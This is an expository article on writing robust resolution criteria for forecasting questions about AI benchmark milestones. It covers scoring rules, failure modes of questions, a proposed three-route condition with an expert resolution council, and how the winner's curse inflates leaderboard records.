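# Robust resolution conditions for forecasting questions about AI progress

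## How an AI milestone becomes a forecasting question

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with probabilities and that someone later settles by checking what happened. In AI, the event is often a test score, such as a system getting at least 70% on a given exam by a given year. The rules for settling the question are its resolution criteria. It is hard to write robust criteria, meaning ones that still produce a sensible answer when events differ from what the writer expected, for instance when nobody runs the test or a system reaches the score by a shortcut.

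People make these forecasts on forecasting platforms and prediction markets. On a platform such as Metaculus or Good Judgment Open, participants enter a probability, revise it as news comes in, and earn points once the answer is known. On a market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, they trade contracts that pay, say, a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 30%.

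Test scores appeal to question writers because forecasts without a defined measure are vague. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) point out in *Forecasting AI Progress* that most early forecasts about AI concerned machine intelligence in general, for which no measure existed. As a counterexample, they cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a machine would pass the best human in 1997.

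### How scoring works

The simplest scoring rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast, a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 to every question gives a score of 0.25. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament ranked five competing research programs by their cumulative Brier scores on more than 200 questions. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, which depend on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome and so penalize confident errors more heavily. In *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*, which compared bots with professional forecasters at the end of 2024, the top bot scored −8.9 on a scale where 0 meant equal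 accuracy.

Both rules make honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a yes is $p$ and reports $q$. Her expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $q=p$. The catch lies in what $p$ refers to. Only the ruling enters the score, so $p$ is the probability that the question *resolves* yes, and a sensible forecaster reports that number whatever she thinks about the underlying event. If the criteria part company with the event, so does the forecast.

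Scores are also noisy. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) stresses that one outcome is very little evidence of whether 70% was a better forecast than 60%. If the true chance is 70%, the better forecast wins by an average of 0.01 Brier points per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It therefore takes about 340 independent questions for the gap to reach two standard errors. Collections of AI questions tend to be smaller than that. Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed 111 questions on AI progress that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, and found that 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some of the questions had horizons of more than six years, so the other 42 were not all failures. Cancellations shrink the sample further, and Bosse and colleagues estimate that Metaculus has historically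 cancelled about 8% of its questions.

### Benchmarks, thresholds and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark milestone adds a threshold, the score that counts as success. A model's score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts during a test.

Forecasts about MATH, a set of free-response competition problems, show how much such details can move a result. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting*, reviewed forecasts he had commissioned of the highest credibly claimed accuracy on MATH at the end of June 2023. The answer was 69.6%. The paper that reported this figure also included a technique that scored about ten points higher, but the rules disqualified it because its developers had used prohibited training data. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on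 the MATH dataset*, the middle half of the crowd's forecast ran from 70.71 to 79.53, so the ruling on training data determined whether the result fell just below that range or around its top.

A few weeks later, another paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% with a tool for running code. Steinhardt's readers then argued about whether such a result could count. One replied that a comment from early 2022 had already excluded calculators, but conceded that the text of the Metaculus question might not repeat the restriction. The restriction made sense because a system with a script can solve certain contest problems by trying a thousand candidate answers and keeping whichever works, which doesn't test problem solving much. But a forecaster who read only the question could not have known about the restriction.

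### An exam with three scores

Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber worked on AI questions with Metaculus users under the name Parallel. Their *How to write good AI forecasting questions + Question Database* (2019) includes an example that starts from the naive question of whether a neural model (a program built on an artificial neural network) will reach at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. The question is based on a DeepMind paper.

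For *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) generated school-level problems by computer, with two million training examples for each type. They based the problems on a national curriculum up to age 16 but left out geometry because the problems had to be plain text. Their best model got 76% on new problems of the types it had trained on, and 50% on problems that went beyond its training, with larger numbers or longer sums. They then gave it 40 questions from real exams for British 16-year-olds, excluding any with graphs, tables or other figures. It answered 14 correctly (35%), which is about a grade E.

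So the wording of the naive question leaves open whether, in 2019, the answer was already yes, models were 20 points short, or they were 35 points short. The result also depends on the marking. Saxton and colleagues accepted an answer to their generated problems only if it matched the correct one character for character, and on the real exam they gave no credit for plausible attempts, though a human examiner might have. They also left out systems with built-in mathematical operations because they wanted a baseline from general-purpose models, though they had no doubt that such systems would be competitive. It is unclear from the question whether such a system would count as a "neural model".

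### Six ways for a question to fail

Parallel's *Best practices for question writing* sorts problems like these into six kinds of failure. The first is *ambiguity*, where a term such as "AGI" or "hardcoded knowledge" means different things to different readers. The usual check is psychologist Philip Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" among the questions that do not easily pass.

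A question is *underspecified* when its criteria don't cover every possible outcome, even if it defines all its terms. Suppose a question resolves yes if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than human listeners. If an article finds that the software makes fewer errors in a few domains but more in most others, the criteria don't determine how the question should resolve.

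*Spurious resolution* is nearly the opposite problem: the criteria give a clear answer, but a silly one. Parallel's example is a question about whether an incident will cause loss of life in the South China Sea, where several states have rival claims. If a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat and someone drowned, the question would resolve yes, even if the accident had nothing to do with those claims.

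Lagerros and Goldhaber adapted that example from a real question, which Moore, Swift and colleagues print in the supplement to *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. The original was better worded than their adaptation and concerned a "lethal confrontation involving government forces" by the end of 2011. Its successor of January 2012 added the word "significant", and later question writers kept tightening the conditions. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea* (2015) required at least three deaths. The same site's *When will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces*, on China and the Philippines, set the minimum at two, counted only members of the forces, and had a rule for people whose status was in doubt. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, in a question about gunfire in the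 same sea, excluded water cannon, rubber bullets, warning shots and ramming. These exclusions settle the battleship case, but they also mean that a patrol boat could deliberately ram and sink another and the question would still be open.

For benchmark milestones, the most troublesome of the six may be the *trivial pathway*, where an unrelated cause decides the outcome. One example is the question of when a program without hardcoded knowledge will be superhuman at Angry Birds, a game in which players launch birds at structures. Researchers ran a yearly competition in the game, but it attracted little interest, and performance even declined over the years. A good forecaster therefore asks whether anyone with money and competence will work on the problem, and ignores how hard the physics is to simulate. Likewise, a forecast of how efficiently the best program will learn the game Dota 2 is mostly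 a forecast of whether OpenAI decides to build another one. More careful definitions don't fix this problem, because the wording doesn't cause it.

The fifth failure is a *badly set parameter*. Parallel's example is the date by which machines could do 100% of jobs, which may be very different from the date for 99.999%, because an odd job like underwater basket weaving might stay unautomated for reasons nobody cares about. Benchmark thresholds are also hard to set because scores can move so fast. When Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) opened, the record was about 7%, and the question resolved at 94.8%. Few people in 2021 would have picked a yes-or-no threshold that was still uncertain three years later. Forecasting the score itself avoids choosing a threshold, but the range of possible answers can also be badly set. *What will be the best performance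 on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a market on a set of very hard mathematics problems, replaced an earlier version and used new score bands because AI systems had already exceeded expectations on the earlier one.

Finally, some questions *reward dishonest forecasts*. If the question is whether the world will end in 2024, a forecaster will be scored only if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is $p$ and reports $q$, her expected Brier penalty is $(1-p)q^2$. She minimises it by reporting zero, or the lowest number the platform allows, however high $p$ is.

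### Indicators and the events behind them

Several of these failures fit a compact test that Allan Dafoe set out in an appendix to the Future of Humanity Institute's *AI Governance* (2018). Let $E$ be the occurrence, or near occurrence, of the important event, and let $Y$ mean that some system has reached the target. The target is an accurate indicator if

$$P(Y\mid E)\approx 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{not }Y\mid \text{not }E)\approx 1.$$

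A system should almost always reach the target if the important event occurs, and almost never if it doesn't. The battleship example fails the second condition. Angry Birds fails the first, since machines could be capable of superhuman play even if nobody enters one in the contest. Dafoe worries that people may game an indicator (Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its meaning once people aim at it) or that it may be noisy, for example because a target takes on symbolic importance for researchers.

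The "approximately" has to be strict when the event is rare. Suppose $E$ has a probability of 5%, and the target is met in 95% of cases where $E$ happens and 10% of cases where it doesn't. Then $P(Y)=0.0475+0.095=0.1425$, and the probability of $E$ given a yes is $0.0475/0.1425$, or one third. Two thirds of yes resolutions would therefore occur without $E$, even though the error rates are only 5% and 10%.

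Dafoe also wants targets that are not too improbable in the near term, because forecasters learn very little when a series of 1% events fails to happen. He wants the targets specified so well that no judge will later have to ask what the writer meant. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Juan Gil (2021) argued that this precision can conflict with accuracy. He separates ambiguous questions from misaligned ones, whose criteria may be clear but don't capture what the asker wanted to know.

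His example of ambiguity is a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. When the bet came due, the meanings of "regularly", "sells" and "restaurant" were all open to dispute. One candidate restaurant was a company's test kitchen that at first gave the meat away. The bettors turned to an arbiter, who was still unsure of the ruling after making it.

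The misaligned case is a contract on the exchange Tradesports about a North Korean missile launch. Its rules named the US Department of Defense as the only source of confirmation. North Korea launched a missile, but the Department declined to make a statement, so the contract resolved no. Gil doesn't think the rule was an obvious mistake, since the Department's reports normally track launches. He adds that the resolution mainly hurt the forecasters, who seem to have predicted as though confirmation would follow a launch, so their forecasts were still useful to people who wanted to know about launches.

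Tight wording protects forecasters from an arbiter's whims, but it also stops the arbiter from ruling sensibly when the letter of the question diverges from its intent. Looser wording lets a trusted arbiter rule by the spirit of the question, but makes the ruling harder to predict. Forecasters must then guess what one person will decide, which is less interesting than the original task, and cautious forecasters may stay away. On a market, a corrupt arbiter could also bet on his own ruling. Gil considers these drawbacks small when the spirit of the question is plain and people trust the arbiter. Those conditions are fair to expect for missile launches but harder to meet for AI milestones, where people may reasonably disagree about what a score was supposed to measure.

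A tight version of the mathematics question could require a score of at least 70% on the harder set of tests that Saxton and colleagues released, with answers matched character for character, no outside calculator, and the result reported in a public paper dated before 1 January 2021. That would leave little to dispute. But a laboratory with a far better model might never run those tests, and the question would then resolve no for the same reason as in the Angry Birds example. Lagerros and Goldhaber kept a credible report of the score as one way to resolve yes and added two others that rely on the judgement of a council of experts, so forecasters also have to predict the council's judgement.

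## The three-route condition and the expert council proposed in 2019

Under Lagerros and Goldhaber's condition, the mathematics question resolves yes if any one of three things happens by 2021. The first is that someone publishes a credible report of a neural model scoring at least 70% on the task suite from the 2019 DeepMind paper (the report route). The second is that a council of experts judges it 95% likely that "such a model could be implemented, were a sufficiently competent lab to try" (the counterfactual route). The third is that a neural model does something on another benchmark that the council is 95% confident is equally impressive (the equivalence route). A three-route condition is any condition that can be met in these three ways.

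The question comes from a database of 76 questions that the pair released in 2019, which has a column for how well each question avoids the six failures. They thought the question was open to several of these failures without its detailed resolution condition, but rated its robustness as high with the condition included.

### What each route repairs

The report route specifies a set of tests, which removes much of the ambiguity in "a high school mathematics exam". It is also the only route an outsider can check without asking for anyone's opinion. Its weakness, as in the Angry Birds example, is that somebody has to run the tests and publish the score.

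Forecasters on Metaculus ran into this. On one AI question, performance improved less than they expected, apparently because nobody had tried. On another, a system met the technical requirements, but nobody submitted the work to a journal, as the rules required. By July 2021, 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date had resolved. The median forecasts implied that about 17 would resolve yes, but 11 did. Over-optimism about AI would also produce this gap, so it's unclear how much of it came from milestones that were within reach but nobody claimed.

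Lagerros and Goldhaber explain the counterfactual route with the board game Othello. Suppose someone in 2000 forecasts that a superhuman Othello program that learns only by playing against itself will be possible by 2020. They think the forecast was very plausibly right, because AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, should work for Othello too. But they say nobody had bothered to build one for Othello, so on a strict reading the forecast was wrong. A careful forecaster in 2000 would therefore have thought much more about who might want an Othello program in 2020 than about what drives progress in AI.

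Under their rewording, the question is whether it would seem more than 95% certain that someone could create the program in a hypothetical experiment, using the AI technology available in 2020 and staying within certain resource limits. This fixes both the date of the technology and the budget. The mathematics question sets no budget and mentions only a "sufficiently competent lab". That phrase is nearly circular, because a lab that tried and failed would have shown that it wasn't sufficiently competent. The council would have to choose a budget itself, and its answer might depend on whether it imagined a university group with one machine or DeepMind with unlimited resources.

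The equivalence route covers cases where people run a different experiment from the one in the question. Lagerros and Goldhaber give the example of OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the team game Dota 2. If researchers later train agents on a new version of Dota, someone has to judge how the results compare with OpenAI Five's. Without a rule for this, forecasters have to guess which version researchers will be using, and the pair would rather ask about such trends in a separate question.

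The comparison is harder when the new benchmark is more difficult than the old one, which is often why people switch. The council must then decide what score on the harder test is as impressive as 70% on the easier one, with no scale for measuring impressiveness. One member might judge by how hard the problems are for people, and another by how far the result exceeds the previous record.

The two added routes protect against a false no but not against a false yes. Lagerros and Goldhaber admitted that a model overfitted to a benchmark could still cause a false yes.

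### The planned council

The judges were to be the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, which Parallel launched as a trial in 2019 and offered to any forecasting project. It is separate from Metaculus' own Resolution Councils. Parallel wanted the council to answer counterfactual and equivalence questions and to settle what terms mean, such as how much a designer may shape a system's rewards before the system no longer counts as learning "from first principles". Parallel also wanted it to make evaluations that are hard to tie to any event, such as how plausible the judges will find a given research agenda in three years.

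Parallel planned to start with at least five members and perhaps grow to 20 or more. Members needed a technical background in AI, at the level of a PhD student or above, and some understanding of forecasting, including how a question's literal wording can diverge from its intent. They were to come from a range of organisations and technical fields. With enough members, Parallel could draw the judges for each verdict at random.

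The council would meet once per batch of questions, roughly every quarter. Parallel estimated that each member would spend one hour evaluating the questions at the start, two hours settling the resolutions, and the equivalent of two to six hours on overheads. A council of five would therefore spend 25 to 45 hours of expert time per batch, and its members would receive a symbolic honorarium. Members would publicly pledge to answer to the best of their ability on a date fixed in advance, and would then attend and vote. A majority vote would decide yes-or-no questions.

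Project staff would contact the council through a form, *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, and were promised a reply within a week on whether the council could take the case. They had to enter the request exactly as the members would see it. Forecasters were supposed to know the same wording, which was sensible because they had to predict how the council would rule on it. Parallel chose which requests to accept and might add a briefing before the vote, so it had some influence over the verdicts without having a vote.

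Parallel intended to add each verdict to its *AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019), a shared set of definitions for question writers. A writer could cite a numbered version of the dictionary so that later changes wouldn't affect an open question. But the verdicts would have been less useful as precedents because council members didn't have to justify their votes. If the council ruled, without giving reasons, that 40% on a new benchmark was as impressive as 70% on an old one, a forecaster would learn little about how to judge a third benchmark.

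There is no clear evidence that the council ever issued a verdict. The dictionary was supposed to grow with each ruling, but its latest release is still version 0.3.0, from 2019. The forecasting researcher David Manheim later described the council as a proposal by Lagerros and Goldhaber. The council may still have issued a few verdicts, especially since the request form allowed private ones, but it doesn't seem to have become the public service its founders planned.

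The idea reappeared in 2023 in *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list by Nuño Sempere and Misha Yagudin that Open Philanthropy commissioned. Many of its questions refer to a "resolution council", for which Sempere and Yagudin wrote their own specification. They mostly wanted the council to give its best estimates of quantities, such as the computation used in the largest training run by a given year or the share of GDP that will go to salaries. They expected the Chinese government not to disclose its spending on AI training, so they left the council to make a good-faith guess at the figure.

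A council that returns a number doesn't need a 95% bar, and a forecaster who is slightly off loses only a little. But Sempere and Yagudin left most of their benchmark milestones as plain scores. They came closest to the counterfactual route with a question about when an AI will first write a paper that could appear in a good humanities journal, and they suggested having experts assess whether it could. They also remarked that a council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters about how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover a very large training run would bring, so asking it would somewhat defeat the point.

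### Whose confidence the 95% measures

The 95% in the counterfactual route is the chance that a hypothetical project would succeed, while in the equivalence route it is confidence in a comparison between two existing results. More evidence about those results might not settle the comparison, because council members can agree on every fact and still disagree about what is impressive.

Neither clause specifies how to combine the members' opinions. Parallel's general plan was a majority vote, which it considered the only fair method when the ruling has to be yes or no. Under that plan, each member votes yes if she is at least 95% confident, so a member who is 90% sure and one who is 10% sure both vote no. With an odd number of members, the council rules yes exactly when its median member is at least 95% confident.

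The median can be far from the average. Suppose five members put the chance at 96%, 96%, 95%, 40% and 30%. The council votes yes, three to two, although the average is only 71%. If instead two members say 99% and three say 94%, the council votes no, although the average is 96%. A platform could reasonably prefer either the average or the median, but it should add a sentence to the criteria stating which it uses, because forecasters would need to give different probabilities under the two rules.

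The date raises a similar problem. Read literally, the mathematics question requires the council to *judge* by 2021 that such a model is feasible, so a capability that appeared in November 2020 could miss the deadline if the next quarterly meeting was in January. The Othello wording avoids this by asking what was possible with the technology of 2020, whenever the judges meet. They can then use later evidence, which helps them get the answer right but may make something seem obviously feasible in 2020 because somebody has since done it.

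A question that asks *when* a milestone will happen has at least four candidate dates: when the capability became feasible, when someone built the system, when a report appeared, and when the council voted. The high bar makes the council's date later. If the median member's confidence in feasibility is 50% in January, 80% in July and 95% the following January, the council dates the milestone a year after its median member thought it as likely as not. The other two routes can make the resolution date earlier, because the first route to succeed sets it. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the earliest of three dates, which will often come before her best guess for any one of them.

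### What "either/or" does to the errors

Some invented figures make the trade-off clearer. Suppose that when the capability exists, the report route succeeds 60% of the time. If it fails, the counterfactual route succeeds with a chance of 70%, and if that fails too, the equivalence route succeeds with a chance of 50%. The condition then misses the milestone only if all three fail:

$$0.40\times0.30\times0.50=0.06.$$

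The report route alone would miss 40% of real milestones, so this is a large improvement. Now suppose that the capability doesn't exist, and that the routes wrongly say yes with chances of 5%, 3% and 3%, again each given that the earlier ones said no. The chance of a false yes is

$$1-0.95\times0.97\times0.97\approx0.106,$$

or about 11%, compared with 5% for the report route alone. In terms of Dafoe's test, $P(Y\mid E)$ rises from 0.60 to 0.94, while $P(\text{not }Y\mid\text{not }E)$ falls from 0.95 to 0.89.

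Whether this is a good trade depends on the capability's prior probability, $\pi$. The report route alone resolves wrongly with probability $0.40\pi+0.05(1-\pi)$, and the three-route condition with probability $0.06\pi+0.106(1-\pi)$. The three-route condition therefore makes fewer mistakes when $\pi$ is above about 0.14, where the two are equal. It makes more when $\pi$ is lower, because most of the chances for error are then chances to resolve yes wrongly.

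Even where the three routes do better overall, they improve only the reliability of a no. At $\pi=0.5$, a no from the report route leaves a 30% chance that the capability exists, while a no from the three-route condition leaves about 6%. A yes becomes less reliable, with the chance that the capability exists falling from 92% to 90% at $\pi=0.5$ and from 39% to 32% at $\pi=0.05$. Someone who wants a warning that a dangerous capability might be close would probably accept this, but someone who plans to announce a breakthrough based on a yes should be more careful.

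The 95% bar concerns how often the council should be right when it says yes, which is different from a 5% false-alarm rate. The third route is used only after two others have failed to find the capability, which makes it much less likely that the capability exists. At $\pi=0.5$, the capability exists but the first two routes miss it in 6% of all cases, and it doesn't exist and they correctly give a no in 46%. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the third route then gives a correct yes in 3% of all cases and a false yes in about 1.4%, so only 68% of its yeses are correct. For 95% of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.3%. The same calculation for the counterfactual route gives 91%, which is also below the bar.

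So a council that took its standard seriously would have to treat the earlier failures as evidence. If a score would be valuable and easy to get, and no lab has reported it, that is some evidence that it isn't attainable. In the Othello case, the lack of a reported score is very weak evidence, since hardly anyone was trying.

More judges can lower the error rate, but only if their mistakes are independent. If each of five members had a 16% chance of wrongly voting yes, independently of the others, a majority would do so only about 3% of the time. Members who read the same briefing and follow the same research tend to make the same mistakes, and if all their mistakes were the same, the council would still wrongly vote yes 16% of the time.

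### What the mathematics question would have returned

By the end of 2020, enough scores had been published to try the condition on the question it was written for. In the report route, "the task suite" most naturally means the generated problems, because Saxton and colleagues use that phrase for them and treat the 40 questions from real school exams as an external benchmark. But there are two tests of the generated problems, and the condition's wording leaves open which one counts.

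The best model in the original paper scored 76% on new problems of familiar types (interpolation). In *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) raised this to 81.9% with a modified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They trained it for ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Early results from a longer run suggested that at least 84.2% was possible. On problems that go beyond the training data (extrapolation), the score rose only from 50% to 54.7%.

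A judge could also combine the tests. According to *TANGO* (2026), a recent paper that uses the same data, the official files contain 560,000 interpolation and 150,000 extrapolation questions. If every question counts equally, the original model's score is

$$\frac{560\times76\%+150\times50\%}{710}\approx70.5\%,$$

which just passes. If each test counts equally, it gets 63% and fails.

| Reading of "the task suite" | Saxton and colleagues | Schlag and colleagues | Report route by the end of 2020 |
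|---|---:|---:|---|
| Interpolation only | 76% | 81.9% | Yes |
| Both tests, equal weight per question | 70.5% | 76.2% | Yes |
| Both tests, equal weight per test | 63% | 68.3% | No |
| Extrapolation only | 50% | 54.7% | No |

On the first two readings, the answer was already yes before Lagerros and Goldhaber wrote the question, and the council would have had nothing to decide. They presumably didn't intend this, since there is no point in forecasting a score that has already been published. A forecaster might have inferred that they meant extrapolation, or the exam in the question's title, but the printed condition specifies neither. The counterfactual and equivalence routes can't fix this mistake, because meeting any one of the three routes is enough to resolve the question as yes.

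People would also have learned little from that yes resolution about how well models do school mathematics. The original model scored at least 90% on adding and subtracting several numbers, and about the same on multiplying and dividing them, but only about 50% when a problem mixed all four operations with brackets. When Saxton and colleagues asked one trained model to calculate 17 times 4, it answered 68 if the question ended with a full stop and 69 if it didn't. The model also answered 6 when asked to add seven ones. The researchers concluded that the models had learned fairly shallow tricks for many types of problem.

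If extrapolation alone counts, the report route returns no and the counterfactual route becomes worth examining. *Enhancing Neural Mathematical Reasoning by Abductive Combination with Symbolic Library* (2022) reported 73.4% on extrapolation for an ordinary transformer combined with a symbolic library, which is software with ready-made mathematical operations. The score was 77.3% with the network that Schlag and colleagues had designed. These systems were small, with fewer than 60 million adjustable weights, so a shortage of computing power probably didn't keep others from passing 70% earlier. Saxton and colleagues had expected systems with built-in operations to be competitive.

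This makes it fairly plausible that a competent lab could have reached 70% by the end of 2020, if a network with a symbolic library counts as a neural model. It is much less plausible that a council meeting at the time would have been 95% sure of this. The best published score was more than 15 points short, and researchers had yet to work out the method that later closed the gap. A council would most likely have said no. The 2022 paper would then have given its members reason to doubt their verdict, but only after forecasters had been scored.

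The model answered 14 of the 40 questions on the real exam correctly and would have needed 28. Saxton and colleagues thought it "may be possible" for a standard network to excel at unseen exams if it had training data based on the syllabus and a way to take in graphs and figures. That is well short of 95% confidence. They also thought it implausible that models trained only on their generated problems would do well on real exams, which phrase questions and answers in more varied ways. So the counterfactual route would probably have returned no here as well.

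On this reading, the equivalence route would have had little evidence to support it. In August 2021, the best accuracy on MATH was only about 7%. MATH problems are much harder than those on an exam for 16-year-olds, so a low score on them could in principle match 70% on the school exam, but only a generous council would have been 95% confident that 7% did. The route is harder to judge for the extrapolation test, because the council would first have to decide what makes 70% on that test impressive.

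### Predicting the judges

Manheim grants that a council can bring a resolution closer to the intent of a question, but objects that it moves the problem to somebody else. The experts still have to work out how to decide, although leaving this to them may take less work than writing rules for every case in advance. The platform also has to recruit and manage them, and forecasters end up predicting what the experts will say, which may differ from what will happen.

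With the invented figures from above, this difference is easy to calculate. A forecaster who believes that the capability has a 30% chance of existing should enter

$$0.30\times0.94+0.70\times0.106\approx36\%$$

under the three-route condition. Under the report route alone, she should enter $0.30\times0.60+0.70\times0.05\approx22\%$. Her view of AI is the same in both cases. A reader who sees 36% on the platform could recover the 30% only by knowing the error rates of the routes, and nobody knows those for a council with no record of verdicts.

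Written rules don't fully avoid this problem. Manheim's example is a set of questions about how many COVID-19 cases and deaths would be "reported/estimated" by 31 March 2021, according to Johns Hopkins University. Because testing was limited, reported and estimated totals were far apart. Forecasters spent part of their discussion guessing which of the two the platform would use, which they could at least have asked a council.

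Lagerros and Goldhaber had anticipated the objection in 2019, when they discussed questions that ask only for an evaluation. They proposed choosing the evaluators carefully, so that forecasters would generally find it easier to predict the underlying event than the evaluators' opinions. A forecaster who wants a good score would then study the event and trust the evaluators to judge it correctly. The evaluators' opinions would also have to track something that matters, since they could be perfectly predictable and still be wrong.

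This works well for Othello, where most experts would presumably agree and it hardly matters who sits on the council, but less well when competent people disagree, which is when a council is most needed. For example, a forecaster in 2020 could have tried to estimate how much symbolic libraries would help on the extrapolation test. But because Parallel intended to make the council's membership public, she might have done better to find out whether three of its five members considered a network with a symbolic library a neural model.

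## Why the best score overstates progress

The best score on a benchmark can overstate progress in the field, because choosing the highest score also favours systems that overfit the test. Lagerros and Goldhaber attributed this to the winner's curse and Goodhart's law. They knew that their three-route condition didn't solve the problem, and wrote in 2019 that they didn't yet have a good default way to resolve such questions.

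The winner's curse and Goodhart's law overlap, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Under the winner's curse, the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the quality of whatever produced it, because luck contributed to the result. The idea comes from auctions, where the winning bidder for an oil field of uncertain value is often the company that overestimated it most. Goodhart's law applies when people aim at the measure, but the winner's curse can occur even if nobody does so and nobody cheats.

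### The best of twenty scores

We can write a system's score on a test as $S=T+\varepsilon$. $T$ is its true accuracy, the share it would get right from an endless supply of similar items, and $\varepsilon$ is luck, which averages zero for any one system. But a question about whether *any* system has reached 70% depends only on the largest $S$, and the system with the largest $S$ has probably been lucky.

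Suppose a test has 100 items and a system's true accuracy is 66%. The standard deviation of its score is $\sqrt{0.66\times0.34/100}$, or about 4.7 points, and it gets 70 or more items right with a chance of about 23%. If 20 such systems each take their own test of 100 random items, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.77^{20}\approx0.995.$$

The question is nearly certain to resolve yes, although every system is four points short.

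The expected best score is roughly $T+a_k\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $a_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 5, 20 and 100 draws, $a_k$ is about 1.16, 1.87 and 2.51, so the expected best scores are about 71.5%, 75% and 78%. Most of the inflation comes from the first few attempts.

Criteria can also contain a maximum that is easy to overlook. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) is about RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and accepts the score "at any time budget between 8h and 32h". A laboratory that tries three time budgets therefore gets three chances to reach 1.5 with the same system.

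Systems usually take the same test, which weakens the effect. Easy items raise all the scores together, which doesn't help one system overtake another. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected excess of the best one falls to $a_k\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho=0.75$, the excess for 20 systems halves to about 4.4 points, and the chance that at least one passes drops from 99.5% to about 59%. With perfect correlation, that chance would be 23%, the same as for a single system.

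High correlations between systems' scores are realistic. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests. When they split the hidden data at random and scored the 50 leading entries on each half, the scores mostly rose or fell together from one half to the other, because the best entries failed on roughly the same items. However, if a test is unusually easy for a whole generation of systems, comparing their scores on the same items won't reveal it.

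If a question asks when a system will first reach 70%, lucky scores can make it resolve too early. Suppose the true accuracy of leading systems grows by 10 points a year and 20 of them take independent 100-item tests at about the same time. The expected best score reaches 70% when true accuracy is about 61%, so the question resolves about 11 months early. With a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, it resolves about five months early.

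Even if only one new system takes a fresh test each month, there is close to an even chance that one will have passed by six months before true accuracy reaches 70%, because every earlier month was another chance to get lucky. Faster progress shrinks the error in the date. The record on MATH rose by about 29 points a year between 2021 and 2024, and at that pace nine points of luck move the date by less than four months.

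### How large the effect is on real leaderboards

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the systems on it, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They scaled this excess to estimate how much the top score is inflated at the benchmark's full size. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and were above one point on seven benchmarks. The largest was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

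To check the method, they used half of each benchmark's tasks to choose a winner and the other half to score it again. The correction cut the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. Both errors would be smaller on the full benchmarks, because scores based on more tasks are less noisy.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two systems shared the lead at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score was inflated by 0.9 points, although other ways of resampling the tasks gave 1.1 to 1.2. The standard deviation of a single score is about 1.8 points, and 13 systems were too close to separate from the leaders. If 13 equally good systems had independent errors of that size, the best score would be about three points too high. The estimates are much lower, probably because the systems were all tested on the same tasks, which cancels much of the noise.

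Whether 0.9 points matters depends on the milestone's threshold. A score of 79.2% is comfortably above 75%, but it isn't convincing evidence that a system has reached 79%. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. A question with a threshold just above the current record is therefore likely to resolve because of an increase that luck could explain.

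*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this kind of error as the easiest to correct, by using Bayes' rule. If the true accuracies of comparable systems have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and both skill and luck are roughly normal, then

$$E[T\mid S]=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}(S-\mu).$$

With $\mu=66$, $\tau=3$ and $\sigma=4.7$, a system that scores 74% has an expected true accuracy of 68.3%, which is below the 70% threshold. If $\tau$ is 6, the same score implies 70.9%, which is above it. The correction is easy once everyone agrees on $\tau$, the spread of skill. But forecasters who disagree about how fast AI is improving will also disagree about $\tau$, so the resolution criteria would have to fix the parameter values in advance.

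### Tuning, contamination and narrow success

A record score can also overstate a system's skill for reasons other than luck. Developers may run the same test many times while building a system and keep the changes that raise the score, which fits the system to those particular items. Test questions or answers may be in the training data (contamination). Or a system may do well on new items of the same kind but still lack the wider skill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls it "benchmaxxing" when developers prioritise high scores even though their models lag at the abilities the tests are meant to measure.

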